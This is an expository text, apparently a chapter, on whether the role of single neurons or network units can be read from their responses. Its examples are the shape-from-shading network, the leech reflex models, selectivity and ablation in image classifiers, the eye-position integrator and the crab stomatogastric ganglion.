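| Receptive field | Connections to the output units | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly oriented | Differ by preferred orientation, but little by curvature | Indicates the direction of greatest curvature |
| Mostly oriented | Differ between convex and concave, but little by orientation | Indicates whether the surface bulges or is hollow |
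| Circular (a few units) | Differ between the larger and the smaller curvature | Indicates the ratio of the two curvatures |

The units in the top and middle rows supplied different information about the surface, but an investigator who recorded only their responses to bars of light would have had no reason to treat them as two types.

Sejnowski and Lehky repeated the training from different random connection strengths and found the same three types each time, although the details of the receptive fields varied. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. The rest developed no pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference. However, the classification did not explain everything. Some receptive fields were irregular, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought that combinations of units might carry information that no unit carried alone.

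The output units are an even clearer example, because there is no doubt about what they represent. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested these units with bars of light, the units responded best to a particular orientation, responded evenly wherever the bar lay in the receptive field, and responded less if the bar was too long. Some complex cells in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, have the same properties. A physiologist who found these units in an animal could reasonably have concluded that they detect short lines.

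### Whether the visual cortex does the same

In this network, units that respond like edge detectors help compute curvature, so responses alone do not establish that a cell detects edges. This does not show that cells in the cortex compute curvature, and Sejnowski and Lehky claimed only that detecting boundaries is not the sole possible function of such cells. One cell could also contribute to both functions. People can judge curvature from shading only approximately, and they also use other cues such as an object's outline, so Sejnowski and Lehky expected any network like theirs to be a small part of a larger system.

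The resemblance to the cortex is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sejnowski and Lehky modeled the input units on cells in the retina and built orientation into the output units. A network trained to output an orientation may well develop oriented receptive fields even if the task doesn't involve curvature.

Projective fields are also harder to use in a brain. Sejnowski and Lehky could interpret a hidden unit's connections because they had designed the output code and knew what every output unit stood for. A cell in primary visual cortex connects to other cells whose functions are also in question. Even with a complete list of its effects on those cells, researchers could not infer its role unless they had a hypothesis about what those cells do.

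Sejnowski and Lehky suggested showing shaded, curved surfaces to simple and complex cells. The later recordings closest to this test came from area V4, an intermediate stage of the visual system, rather than from primary visual cortex. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, recorded from 124 neurons in two monkeys. They showed the monkeys images of eight irregularly dented spheres, each lit from four directions, and flat-looking control images made by rearranging or simplifying the shading. Of the 119 neurons that responded to the images, 45% responded differently to different shapes and 55% to different directions of light.

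Most of these preferences were weak. Arcizet and colleagues measured selectivity as the difference between a neuron's largest and smallest responses divided by their sum. The median for shape was 0.30, so a typical neuron responded a little under twice as strongly to its best shape as to its worst. Neurons did not consistently prefer the solid-looking shapes to the controls. But when they grouped the images by the responses of all the neurons together, the shaded shapes separated from the controls. They concluded that V4 takes part in coding shape from shading at the population level.

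Nielsen (2019) reported a clearer preference in *Clustering of 3D and 2D Shape Information in Area V4*, where a substantial fraction of V4 neurons responded more to realistically shaded solid shapes than to flat ones. Neurons with each preference formed separate clusters. The flat control images were silhouettes with the same outlines, which may account for some of the difference. Cells further along the same pathway also signal solid shape, but *The Extraction of Depth Structure from Shading and Texture* notes that the experiments combined shading with other cues, so shading's contribution was unclear.

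These findings make it more plausible that the visual system uses shading in roughly the way the network did. They leave the question about simple cells open, partly because the recordings come from another area and partly because all three studies concern what neurons respond to. By Lehky and Sejnowski's argument, a strong response to a shaded sphere would not show that a simple cell computes curvature, just as a response to an edge does not show that it detects boundaries.

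### The leech's bending reflex

In the leech, researchers could measure both what drives a neuron and what the neuron affects. They also knew the circuit's overall function, which is to bend the body away from a touch. The muscles under the touched spot contract and those on the opposite side relax. Each of the 21 segments in the middle of the body has its own cluster of neurons, and one cluster is enough to produce the reflex, according to *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, a review of such circuits.

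Four pressure-sensitive neurons, called P cells, provide the main input. Each covers one quarter of the body wall (left back, right back, left belly or right belly). Eight types of motor neuron provide the output, with one type exciting and another inhibiting the muscles in each quarter. Interneurons link the P cells to the motor neurons. Shawn Lockery and William Kristan stimulated the P cells while recording from interneurons, then stimulated the interneurons while recording from motor neurons. This gave them the strengths of most of each interneuron's input and output connections.

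Researchers looking for the interneurons that bend the leech away from a touch on its back selected cells that are excited by the P cells for the back and that excite the motor neurons for contracting the back. They found nine types, eight of which come in left and right pairs. But most of these cells received substantial input from three or all four P cells, so they were also active when something touched the belly, and they still excited muscles in the back that should have been relaxing.

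One possible explanation was that Lockery and Kristan had missed the important cells, and that the leech has separate interneurons for each direction of bending. The other was that a population of cells with mixed effects could produce every movement, with the unwanted effects cancelling out. It was not obvious that this would work, because neurons do not simply add up their inputs and the motor neurons also act on one another. To find out, Lockery, Wittenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Function of identified interneurons in the leech elucidated using neural networks*, used back-propagation to train model networks to reproduce the measured relation between input and output. They then compared the resulting interneurons with the real ones.

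Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski, in *Neural Network Analysis of Distributed Representations of Dynamical Sensory-Motor Transformations*, made the model more realistic. Their version had four sensory neurons, 10 interneurons and eight motor neurons, whose voltages changed over time. They fixed the connections among motor neurons at strengths measured in the leech, and allowed only excitatory connections from sensory neurons to interneurons, because they had seen no other kind. Training adjusted the rest. After 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, the model closely reproduced the voltages recorded in all eight types of motor neuron when the P cells were active singly or in pairs.

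The model's interneurons resembled the leech's. They received substantial input from three or four sensory neurons and affected most of the motor neurons. None specialised in one direction, and most were active in every form of bending. In each form, only some of their effects suited the movement.

A simplified circuit with two interneurons shows how this can work. A touch on the back drives interneuron A with strength 2 and interneuron B with strength 1, while a touch on the belly does the reverse. A excites the motor neuron for the back and inhibits the one for the belly, and B does the opposite.

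| Touch | Activity of A | Activity of B | Back motor neuron (A − B) | Belly motor neuron (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Belly | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |

When something touches the belly, A still excites the back's motor neuron by 1, which works against the movement, but B inhibits that neuron by 2, so the back relaxes. Ablating A would reverse the response to a touch on the back and strengthen the response to a touch on the belly, which would confuse anyone who thought of A as a cell for one movement.

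The leech models show that interneurons of the kind Lockery and Kristan found are sufficient for the reflex, but they do not rule out specialised interneurons that nobody has found. *Encoding of Tactile Stimuli by Mechanoreceptors and Interneurons of the Medicinal Leech* notes that the search was limited to cells that respond to P cells, because researchers assumed that P cells trigger the reflex. The match was also inexact, which Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski attributed to the missing cells. They proposed a model with a second pool of interneurons to predict the connections of the cells still to be found.

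Some of the leech's interneurons respond quickly to the P cells, some slowly and some in both ways, and the same three patterns emerged in the model. This similarity is less impressive because Lockery, Fang and Sejnowski had given the model both fast and slow connections from its sensory neurons, so training only had to mix them in different proportions.

In the curvature network, a hidden unit's connections to the outputs were usually enough to suggest its role. Lockery and Kristan had the corresponding measurements for the leech, but the cells still seemed to be doing the wrong thing. Their effects made sense only when added together, because the leech has to use the same cells to bend in several directions. The physiologist David Robinson, who worked on similar models of eye movements, was more pessimistic about explaining individual hidden units.

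### Selective units and important units

Researchers who study artificial networks have often relied on the same kind of evidence as the early physiologists. They looked for units that respond mainly to one category of image, and took these to be the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on three image classifiers, which are small by current standards. For each unit they calculated

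selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that averaged 9 for images of dogs and 1 for everything else would score 0.8. They then ablated the unit by fixing its activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. In the two larger classifiers, a "unit" was a whole feature map, a set of artificial neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image.

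A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with a measure that also counts information a unit carries about several classes. They warned that methods for understanding networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

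They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. This matters because Ukita's 2018 study of orientation selectivity had the opposite result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a follow-up by Matthew Leavitt and Morcos, says Ukita found that ablating highly orientation-selective units did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

Another difficulty is redundancy. If two units carry the same signal and either one is enough, ablating just one has no effect, so both look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that another team ablated many units together, and their results suggested that class selectivity is mildly beneficial after all. Ablating a unit in a trained network also cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units during training.

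Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training, by adding a term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can impair them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, reports that class selectivity is important early in training. It also cites a finding by Leavitt and Morcos that more selective networks are harder to fool with deliberately altered images, while less selective ones cope better with natural distortions.

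### Measuring what a unit contributes

A selectivity score describes what drives a unit, and ablation measures what happens without it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, put the two sides together in a single quantity for each unit and each input. Drawing on Lehky and Sejnowski, they define a unit's contribution as the combination of its receptive field and its projective field. The simplest version is

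contribution of unit j = h_j × ∂y/∂h_j,

where h_j is the unit's activity, y is the output of interest and the derivative is the rate at which y changes with h_j.

In the five-unit network described earlier, for example, hidden unit B has an activity of 1 when both inputs are on, whether the output is A minus B or A plus B. But it contributes −1 to the output in the first case and +1 in the second. A contributes +1 in both, so the contributions add up to 0 and 2, the correct outputs.

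In larger networks the derivative changes with activity, so the simple product can be unreliable. Melander and colleagues mostly used integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual activity. They applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. For each photograph, the output they analyzed was the score of the class the network ranked highest.

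At every layer they examined, more channels (feature maps) were substantially active than contributed substantially to the score. Some highly active channels lowered the score, which could not be inferred from their activity alone. In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the score at some places in the image also tended to strongly lower it at others. This link was weaker in later layers.

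As the leech example shows, units may make sense only in groups, so Melander and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to find "modes", sets of channels that often contribute together. Although the autoencoder was not given the class names, its modes corresponded to particular classes better than single channels did, and better than modes derived in the same way from activity. The advantage over activity was greatest in the middle layers. Some modes also corresponded to features common to several classes, such as shiny wood or hands.

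They tested the modes by removing channels. When they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely associated with the class "black widow", the network largely lost the ability to recognise these spiders, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the leading channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than by activity.

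This does not contradict the 2018 result, because Melander and colleagues also looked for a link to one class, but in the joint effects of groups of channels rather than in the activity of single units. In a vision transformer, another type of image classifier, ablations based on contributions again worked better than those based on activity, but less well than in ResNet-50. The modes come from positive contributions only, so they omit the units that lower an answer's score. For language models, Melander and colleagues had so far studied only how the computation scales.

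They also applied the method to a model of the retina that some of them had previously trained to predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. The model's hidden units correlate well with recordings from real interneurons that were not used in training. Different modes drove the retina's output cells at different moments, and the pattern of light to which a cell was most sensitive changed with the combination of active modes. Sometimes it was the familiar centre and surround, and sometimes an oriented or textured pattern. For these cells, even the receptive field is not fixed, so an investigator cannot measure it just once and then interpret it.

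The retina has no list of classes from which to choose an output of interest, so Melander and colleagues used surprisal, −log₂ P(x), where P(x) is the probability of the output cells' joint response x. A unit therefore made a positive contribution if it made the response more unusual. This choice is reasonable because unusual responses may carry the most information, but the rest of the brain might depend on some other aspect of the output cells' response. The same units would have different contributions to a different output of interest.

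## Holding the eyes still: a known function and uninformative units

The eye-movement system has an obvious output to analyse, the movement of the eyes. Robinson noted in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements* that the system is also simple because opposing eye muscles never contract against each other and the load they move never changes. Researchers can therefore write an equation relating a motor neuron's firing rate to the eye's position and velocity, which is not possible for a limb. By this kind of reasoning, Robinson inferred that some network in the brain must perform integration, in the calculus sense, about two decades before anyone located it. He later argued that researchers can learn little about such a function by recording from single neurons, and that knowing the function does little to help them understand those neurons.

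### Why something has to integrate

Three main systems move the eyes. The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns them to compensate for head movements, the saccadic system makes them jump from one target to another, and smooth pursuit keeps them on a moving target. All three send velocity commands to the same part of the brainstem. In the reflex, for example, the signal comes from the semicircular canals of the inner ear, which measure how fast the head is turning.

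Muscles, however, respond mainly to commands for position. A steady signal holds a muscle at a steady length against a constant load. A velocity command stops when the movement stops, so the eyes would slide back to the centre if the muscles received no other signal.

Robinson approximated the eye and its muscles by a first-order linear equation. Let E be the eye's position and u the drive to the muscles, expressed as the angle at which that drive would eventually hold the eye. Then

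T dE/dt + E = u,

where T is the time constant with which the eye settles. For the eye to follow a velocity command v and stay where the movement ends, E has to equal the integral of v, so the muscles need

u = T v + ∫ v dt.

Suppose, for illustration, that T is 0.2 seconds and the command is 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, which should turn the eyes by 10 degrees. The velocity term alone would supply a drive of 40 and take the eyes to 8.8 degrees. The drive would then drop to zero, and 0.6 seconds later the eyes would be less than half a degree from the centre. The integral adds a drive that climbs to 10 during the command and remains there, so the eyes reach 10 degrees and stay.

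*The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, reports that recordings from motor neurons had shown a signal proportional to eye velocity, followed by one proportional to eye position. In 1968 Robinson postulated a network that turns the velocity signal into the position signal. Researchers later found this network in the prepositus nuclei of the brainstem.

He inferred the integrator from only the input, the output and the observation that eyes stay where they have been pointed, without using data from any neuron inside the network. The inference depended on the commands arriving only as velocities, since a separate position command would have made an integrator unnecessary.

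### A memory made of feedback

To hold the eyes at an angle, neurons have to keep firing at a particular rate after their input has stopped. A neuron's activity normally fades in a fraction of a second, but feedback can sustain it. Let r be a unit's firing rate relative to its background rate, τ the time constant with which r fades, and w the strength with which the unit excites itself. Then

τ dr/dt = −r + w r + input.

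Once the input stops, r changes at the rate −(1 − w) r/τ. It therefore decays exponentially, with an effective time constant of

τ / (1 − w).

The table gives the results for τ = 0.1 seconds, and shows what would happen to eyes that started 10 degrees from the centre.

| Feedback w | Effective time constant | Eye position after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 second | 1.4 degrees |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 8.2 degrees |
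| 0.995 | 20 seconds | 9.0 degrees |
| 1 | No decay | 10 degrees |
| 1.005 | Growth instead of decay | 11.1 degrees |

A time constant of 20 seconds requires w = 0.995. Weakening the feedback by half a percent, to 0.99, halves the time constant, and strengthening it by one percent makes the eyes drift outwards. *The autapse* analyses this one-neuron circuit and finds that, with proper tuning, it can store a continuous range of values rather than just "on" or "off". But a single neuron cannot represent how real brains spread this activity over a population.

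In a network, the same formula applies to patterns of activity. An eigenvector of the connection strengths is a pattern that the feedback reproduces in the same proportions, scaled by its eigenvalue, λ. In a linear network whose units share the time constant τ, each of these patterns fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ). For example, two neurons might excite themselves with strength 0.5 and each other with strength 0.495. If both are equally active, each receives 0.995 times its own activity, so the pattern fades with a time constant of 20 seconds. If one is as far above its background rate as the other is below, each receives only 0.005 times its own deviation, and the difference between them fades with a time constant of about 0.1 seconds. The pair therefore stores one number, the sum of their activities.

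Many other combinations of connection strengths would also give an eigenvalue of 0.995, so no single connection has to be exact as long as their combined effect is. Theorists call this arrangement a line attractor, because the network's activity settles onto a line of lasting states, one for each position of the eyes.

The tuning remains almost as delicate when the task is spread over more cells. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* reports that the integrator nuclei of the goldfish contain about 40 neurons. If 40 identical neurons shared the feedback equally and one died, λ would fall from 0.995 to 0.970 and the time constant from 20 seconds to 3.3. An animal presumably has some way to correct such errors, or a mechanism less sensitive to them.

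There is evidence for correction in the goldfish. Researchers rotated the fish's visual surroundings at a velocity proportional to its eye position, imitating the motion it would see if its integrator were badly tuned. *Plasticity and tuning of the time course of analog persistent firing* reports that this training could make both the neurons' firing and the fish's gaze either leaky or unstable. How the brain does the tuning is less clear. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, a 2025 theoretical paper, analyses how the cerebellum might first learn the correction from visual errors, before the integrator itself changes lastingly.

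Slower neurons would also help. If τ were 1 second, w = 0.9 would give a time constant of 10 seconds, and weakening the feedback by one percent would reduce it only to 9.2 seconds. With τ = 0.1 second and w = 0.99, the same weakening would reduce it from 10 seconds to 5. *Balanced cortical microcircuitry for maintaining information in working memory* describes a different remedy, using a model of the cortex in which any drift in activity triggers a signal that opposes it.

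As in the model of binocular rivalry, the wiring diagram does not determine the behaviour, because the diagram is the same whether the time constant is 1 second or 20. *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network*, which uses more realistic model neurons, also attributes the lasting activity to precise tuning rather than to the architecture itself.

### Robinson's argument in both directions

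In *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992), Robinson argued against explaining networks cell by cell. He wrote that hidden units contain "bits and scraps of signals" that give only obscure hints about what the network does. Conversely, someone who knows the function and can describe it with elegant mathematics still has little idea what to expect from the neurons between input and output.

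His evidence for the first claim came from the brainstem region where the three velocity commands converge. A neuron there typically fires at a rate

R = R₀ + r_p v_p + r_v v_v + r_s v_s,

where R₀ is its background rate and v_p, v_v and v_s are the velocity commands for pursuit, the vestibular reflex and saccades. The coefficients differ from neuron to neuron in a seemingly random way. With his colleague Thomas Anastasio, Robinson trained an artificial network to combine the commands, starting from random connection strengths, and its hidden units developed similar mixtures. An investigator who recorded from one of them would have trouble guessing that the network's job was simply to deliver each command to the muscles in the right amount.

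The two also modelled the part of the reflex that moves the eyes vertically and rolls them. Each canal responds most to rotation of the head around one axis, and each muscle turns the eye around another. The preferred axes of the trained hidden units pointed in many directions, and recordings from cats confirmed this for real neurons. An engineer's description of the conversion from canal signals to muscle commands, which uses matrices, would lead one to expect an interneuron to prefer an axis somewhere between a canal's and a muscle's. Robinson doubted that it was meaningful to ask which coordinate system a neuron works in, as physiologists often do, because the units did not behave as if they belonged to any.

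For the second claim, Robinson turned to the integrator. Engineers usually draw it as a box that integrates the velocity command, alongside a direct path that multiplies the command by T. Adding the two gives the drive that the eye muscles need. The circuit in a different diagram produces exactly the same drive. It multiplies the velocity command by T and adds a prediction of the eye's position, which it gets by passing its own output through a model of the eye. Robinson found such diagrams useful for diagnosing disorders, but they don't show how neurons integrate. When he and a colleague trained a network to do the task, it had both direct and feedback paths, so the question of which diagram was correct might have been irrelevant. Its hidden units all carried position and velocity in varying proportions, much like the neurons that physiologists record.

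The mixtures are easier to understand given what the motor neurons need. Suppose a motor neuron needs position plus 0.2 times velocity. It can average one interneuron that carries position plus 0.3 times velocity and another that carries position plus 0.1 times velocity. Countless other pairs would work equally well, and nothing in training from random strengths favours the solution in which one cell carries only position and the other only velocity.

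These examples are good evidence that a function does not determine what each unit will do. Robinson drew a much stronger conclusion, that trying to explain any real neural network cell by cell is futile and that researchers may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels. His examples do not establish this, because he knew the neurons' responses but very little about which neurons were connected. In the earlier paper he had called this lack of knowledge a "true roadblock". The technology to study how small groups of cells pass signals to one another did not yet exist, and without it physiologists could describe what groups of cells do but not how they do it.

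### What the commentators said

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Robinson's article with replies from other researchers. Tsuda (1992), in *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, objected that Robinson had given up on single neurons too early, since a cell may carry several kinds of information in the timing of its impulses. He also thought Robinson had misidentified the main difficulty. We know in advance what a computer is supposed to do, but the hardest question about a brain is what it does, rather than how it does it. Researchers can interpret neurons because they start with an assumption about what the brain is doing. Eye movements are an exception because their function is so easy to see, so they are a poor guide to how often investigators will be able to start from a known function.

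Albert Fuchs and colleagues defended recordings more directly, arguing that puzzling responses become "easily interpretable" once researchers understand the rest of the system. Fetz quoted this remark and agreed with it in *Saving the baby*, his reply to critics of his own companion article. The reply also bears on Robinson, who had suggested, as Fuchs had, that a network works despite its "rogue" cells because cells with appropriate effects outnumber them. Fetz suggested that the rogue cells might make sense as a group if their inappropriate effects cancel, as they do among the interneurons of the leech's bending reflex.

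Fetz mainly argued that the trouble comes from missing information about the rest of the system, not from the recordings. He wrote that a physiologist is only guessing at a neuron's function in an animal, but can demonstrate a unit's function in a model by tracing its connections. If real neurons respond like the model's units while the animal performs the same task, the model suggests what the neurons may be doing.

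This is the best answer to Robinson's claim of futility, because it explains why his units looked uninterpretable and what would help in interpreting them. But it requires knowing the function first, since the model's builder has to choose a task to train it on. The final step also relies on resemblance, which two of Fetz's critics, John Kalaska and Donald Crammond, considered open to selection bias because someone looking for similar units will tend to find them. Fetz replied that researchers should check whether the matching units are typical of the network and of the brain. To go further, they needed to disturb the real circuit or map its connections.

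### Silencing half of the integrator

The integrator has one half on each side of the brain. Neurons in each half fire faster as the eyes turn towards their own side, and the halves inhibit each other. This can act as positive feedback, because if the left side becomes more active, it suppresses the right, which then suppresses the left less. In the early 2000s, this feedback was a leading explanation of how the integrator holds a position.

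*Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator* (2007) reports a test in goldfish. Researchers used drugs to silence one half of the integrator while measuring eye position and the firing of neurons in the other half. If the memory depended on mutual inhibition between the halves, silencing one should have caused drift throughout the eyes' range, but the eyes drifted in only half of it. Each half could still hold the eyes at positions on its own side without the other, so the feedback within each half must be sufficient there.

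As with hearing in guinea pigs, researchers kept their hypothesis about the overall function and revised their account of how the parts perform it. Recordings alone had not settled which explanation was correct, because under either one, activity rises on one side as it falls on the other. Even line-attractor models differ in how strongly the cells excite and inhibit one another, so researchers then disturbed the zebrafish integrator with light.

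Recordings became more informative once researchers knew what to compare them with. Brysch, Leyden and Arrenberg (*Functional architecture underlying binocular coordination of eye position and velocity*, 2019) moved a visual pattern in front of one or both eyes of young zebrafish and imaged activity in the hindbrain, the rear part of the brain. They could then map which cells followed eye position or velocity, and for which eye, but not how the cells were connected.

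### Predicting eye-movement cells from a wiring diagram

*Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior* (Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues, 2024) is based on a map of those connections. The team sliced part of one larval zebrafish's hindbrain and imaged it with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and players of an online game corrected the tracing. The map contained 2,884 neurons, some of them only fragments, and 75,163 synapses. Anatomists had described this part of the hindbrain as diffuse and undifferentiated.

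Vishwanathan and colleagues set aside the neurons that take little or no part in feedback loops, which left 540. They then divided these into two modules with an algorithm that groups neurons by the density of their connections and uses no information about activity. Synapses were about six times as dense within the modules as between them. One module connected strongly to neurons that send signals down the spinal cord to move the body. The other connected to the abducens neurons, which control horizontal eye movements. The eye module split into two groups, one mainly for the eye on the same side of the head and the other mainly for the opposite eye. Each group contained a cycle of three blocks of neurons, with each block connecting mostly to the next.

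To predict activity, they put the diagram into a network model. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

W_ij = ± β N_ij / Σ_k N_ik,

where N_ij is the number of synapses from j to i and the sum counts all the synapses that i receives. If 3 of a neuron's 100 synapses come from one partner, that connection has strength 0.03β. The factor β sets the overall strength of the feedback. Each neuron's firing rate then followed the equation for a unit with feedback, with inputs from all its partners.

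Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated a series of saccades and measured how strongly each model neuron's firing depended on eye position. They compared the results with recordings from 20 other fish by population, because individual neurons could not be matched between fish. In both the model and the recordings, the abducens neurons were the most sensitive to eye position. A class of neurons that receives balance signals from the inner ear showed little sensitivity, and the remaining cells of the eye module varied widely. In the model, the abducens neurons also formed a more sensitive and a less sensitive group, but this split was not clearly visible in the recordings.

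The model's predictions no longer fitted the recordings when Vishwanathan and colleagues counted every place where two neurons came within 5 micrometres of each other as a synapse, or when they shuffled all the connections within the eye module. The model still worked reasonably well when they shuffled connections only within and between two large groups. The recordings therefore support the two-group structure, but they do not test whether the three-block cycles affect behaviour.

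### What the prediction already assumed

The study's title refers to predicting function "from a synaptic wiring diagram", but the prediction relied on a good deal of knowledge about function.

| What Vishwanathan and colleagues already knew or assumed | How they used it |
|---|---|
| 22 neurons carried eye-position signals in the same fish | As the starting point for tracing other neurons |
| Which output neurons move the eyes and which move the body | To identify what each module controls |
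| The class of balance neurons inhibits; the other cells excite | To give each connection a sign |
| Most integrator cells' firing varies linearly with eye position | To choose a linear model |
| Each half of the integrator can work alone | To leave out the other side of the brain |
| Eye and body movements have largely separate controls | To leave out the body module |
| Saccade commands arrive as brief pulses | To design the model's input |
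| Activity persists after a saccade, and fades at a known rate | To set β and the time constant τ |
| The average sensitivity of integrator cells | To scale the predicted sensitivities |

The choice of β matters most for the question of what wiring reveals. Vishwanathan and colleagues set it so that the largest eigenvalue was 0.9 and set τ to about 1 second for the integrator cells, which gives a time constant of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 seconds. Halving β would have reduced the largest eigenvalue to 0.45 and the time constant to about 1.8 seconds, with the same synapse counts. They knew from decades of earlier work, not from the wiring diagram, that this network holds the eyes still, and they adjusted the model to do it.

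The wiring diagram showed that the integrator is organised as two weakly coupled groups, whereas the classic model was a single population with unstructured feedback. The two groups produce two large eigenvalues, and so two lasting patterns of activity. One is roughly the sum of the groups' activities and may hold both eyes turned in the same direction. The other is roughly the difference and may allow the eyes to hold different angles. The requirement to integrate velocity would have given Robinson no reason to expect these particular groups.

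The evidence supports his argument about function more than his pessimism about single units. Robinson's block diagrams could not predict how sensitivity to eye position would vary across several kinds of neuron, but Vishwanathan and colleagues could, using the wiring and a known task. They did not predict the activity of any individual cell, and thought that this might require more detailed models of neurons and synapses. Some roles also remained unclear. One block in the cycle for the same-side eye has hardly any connections to the motor neurons, so someone tracing back from the muscles could easily miss it. Its strongest links outside its own group are with the cells for the other eye, and Vishwanathan and colleagues could say only that it seems to be involved in internal processing.

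This was a common way to use a connectome. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, which also covers models of the fly's visual system, notes that most published simulations of this kind have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. A harder test would be to give the zebrafish diagram to people who did not know it came from a circuit for moving the eyes.

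## The crustacean stomach ganglion: what a wiring diagram leaves open

The zebrafish wiring diagram did not show how strong the integrator's feedback was. Physiologists have worked on this kind of gap for decades in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. They know what the network is for, how its neurons connect and which rhythms it produces, so any difficulty that remains can't come from lacking a hypothesis about its overall function.

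### Two rhythms from thirty neurons

The ganglion contains 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, and produces two rhythms, according to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm every 5 to 15 seconds. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* reports that the gastric mill chews food and the pyloric circuit pumps and filters the chewed food. Both circuits keep running in a dish of saline much as they do in the animal, so physiologists can record from neurons they can individually identify while the circuits are running.

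The pyloric rhythm has three phases. Marder, Bucher and colleagues explain in *Invertebrate Central Pattern Generation Moves along* that one anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons act as a single pacemaker because gap junctions couple them electrically. Their burst of impulses widens the pylorus, the rear part of the stomach, and inhibits the other neurons in the circuit. When the burst ends, the inhibited neurons fire on the rebound, first the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and then the pyloric (PY) neurons. Both types narrow the pylorus.

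The chemical synapses in this circuit are all inhibitory, so a wiring diagram with a sign on every connection would show cells suppressing one another, but not that LP and PY fire because the pacemaker has just inhibited them. This response to inhibition depends on the membrane currents of the two cell types. The delay before each one fires also depends on how quickly the inhibition fades.

Even the diagram was hard to obtain. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls that in the early 1980s she and Judith Eisen found nine circuits linking AB, PD and LP that all fitted their recordings. They identified the real one by using light to kill single neurons or pairs of neurons. LP turned out to inhibit AB only indirectly, by inhibiting the PD neurons, which are electrically coupled to AB. The nine circuits do roughly the same thing, but Marder argues that the difference matters to anyone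 who wants to know how LP regulates the pacemaker.

### Selverston's question

A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythmic movement without timing signals from the senses. In *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, Selverston (1980) doubted that physiologists would ever fully understand any but the simplest of these circuits with the techniques of the day. He thought the main obstacle was that they could not identify and characterise all the interneurons involved. Their data were seldom detailed enough to test a specific model, so they relied on ad hoc explanations that usually proved wrong. Modelling had also added little, which he blamed mostly on the poor data experimentalists had given the modellers.

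Selverston thought a sound model would require knowing the properties of every neuron in the network, the connections between them, and the nonlinear properties and interactions of the synapses. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published his article with replies, including *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980). Peter Getting's reply was titled *Central pattern generators can be understood*, and J. V. Luco wrote about sensory input. Selverston's response, *Toward understanding central pattern generators*, had a more hopeful title than his article.

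Characterising neurons is hard because recording from them can change how they fire, as happened with the circuit that controls the leech's heartbeat. Pairs of interneurons in this circuit inhibit each other and fire in alternation. When researchers isolated the cells with drugs and recorded from inside them, the cells fired steadily, so mutual inhibition seemed to create the rhythm. Later recordings from outside the cells, which Marder and colleagues describe, showed that the isolated neurons usually burst on their own. Piercing them with an electrode had let current leak across the membrane, which stopped the bursting. The wiring was the same under both explanations. In the animal, the inhibition still makes the rhythm more robust.

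Selverston's list does not include a hypothesis about overall function, which is reasonable for a circuit whose function is obvious. But Selverston seems to assume that a circuit's properties are much the same from one animal to the next, so that physiologists can combine measurements from many animals into one account.

### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely a pyloric circuit's parameters must be set to produce a normal rhythm. They simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, connected by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which gave 150 combinations. Each version behaved like a real neuron isolated from the circuit.

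Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. At 0 the synapse has no effect, and at 100 it almost completely determines the receiving cell's voltage while it is active. The three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1, so there were 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of strengths. With 150 combinations of neurons, this gave 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months to simulate.

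| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| In addition, 15 features of the rhythm fall within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features included the length of the cycle and of each neuron's burst. Prinz and colleagues took the normal ranges from recordings of 99 lobsters and accepted values within two standard deviations of the average. A cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

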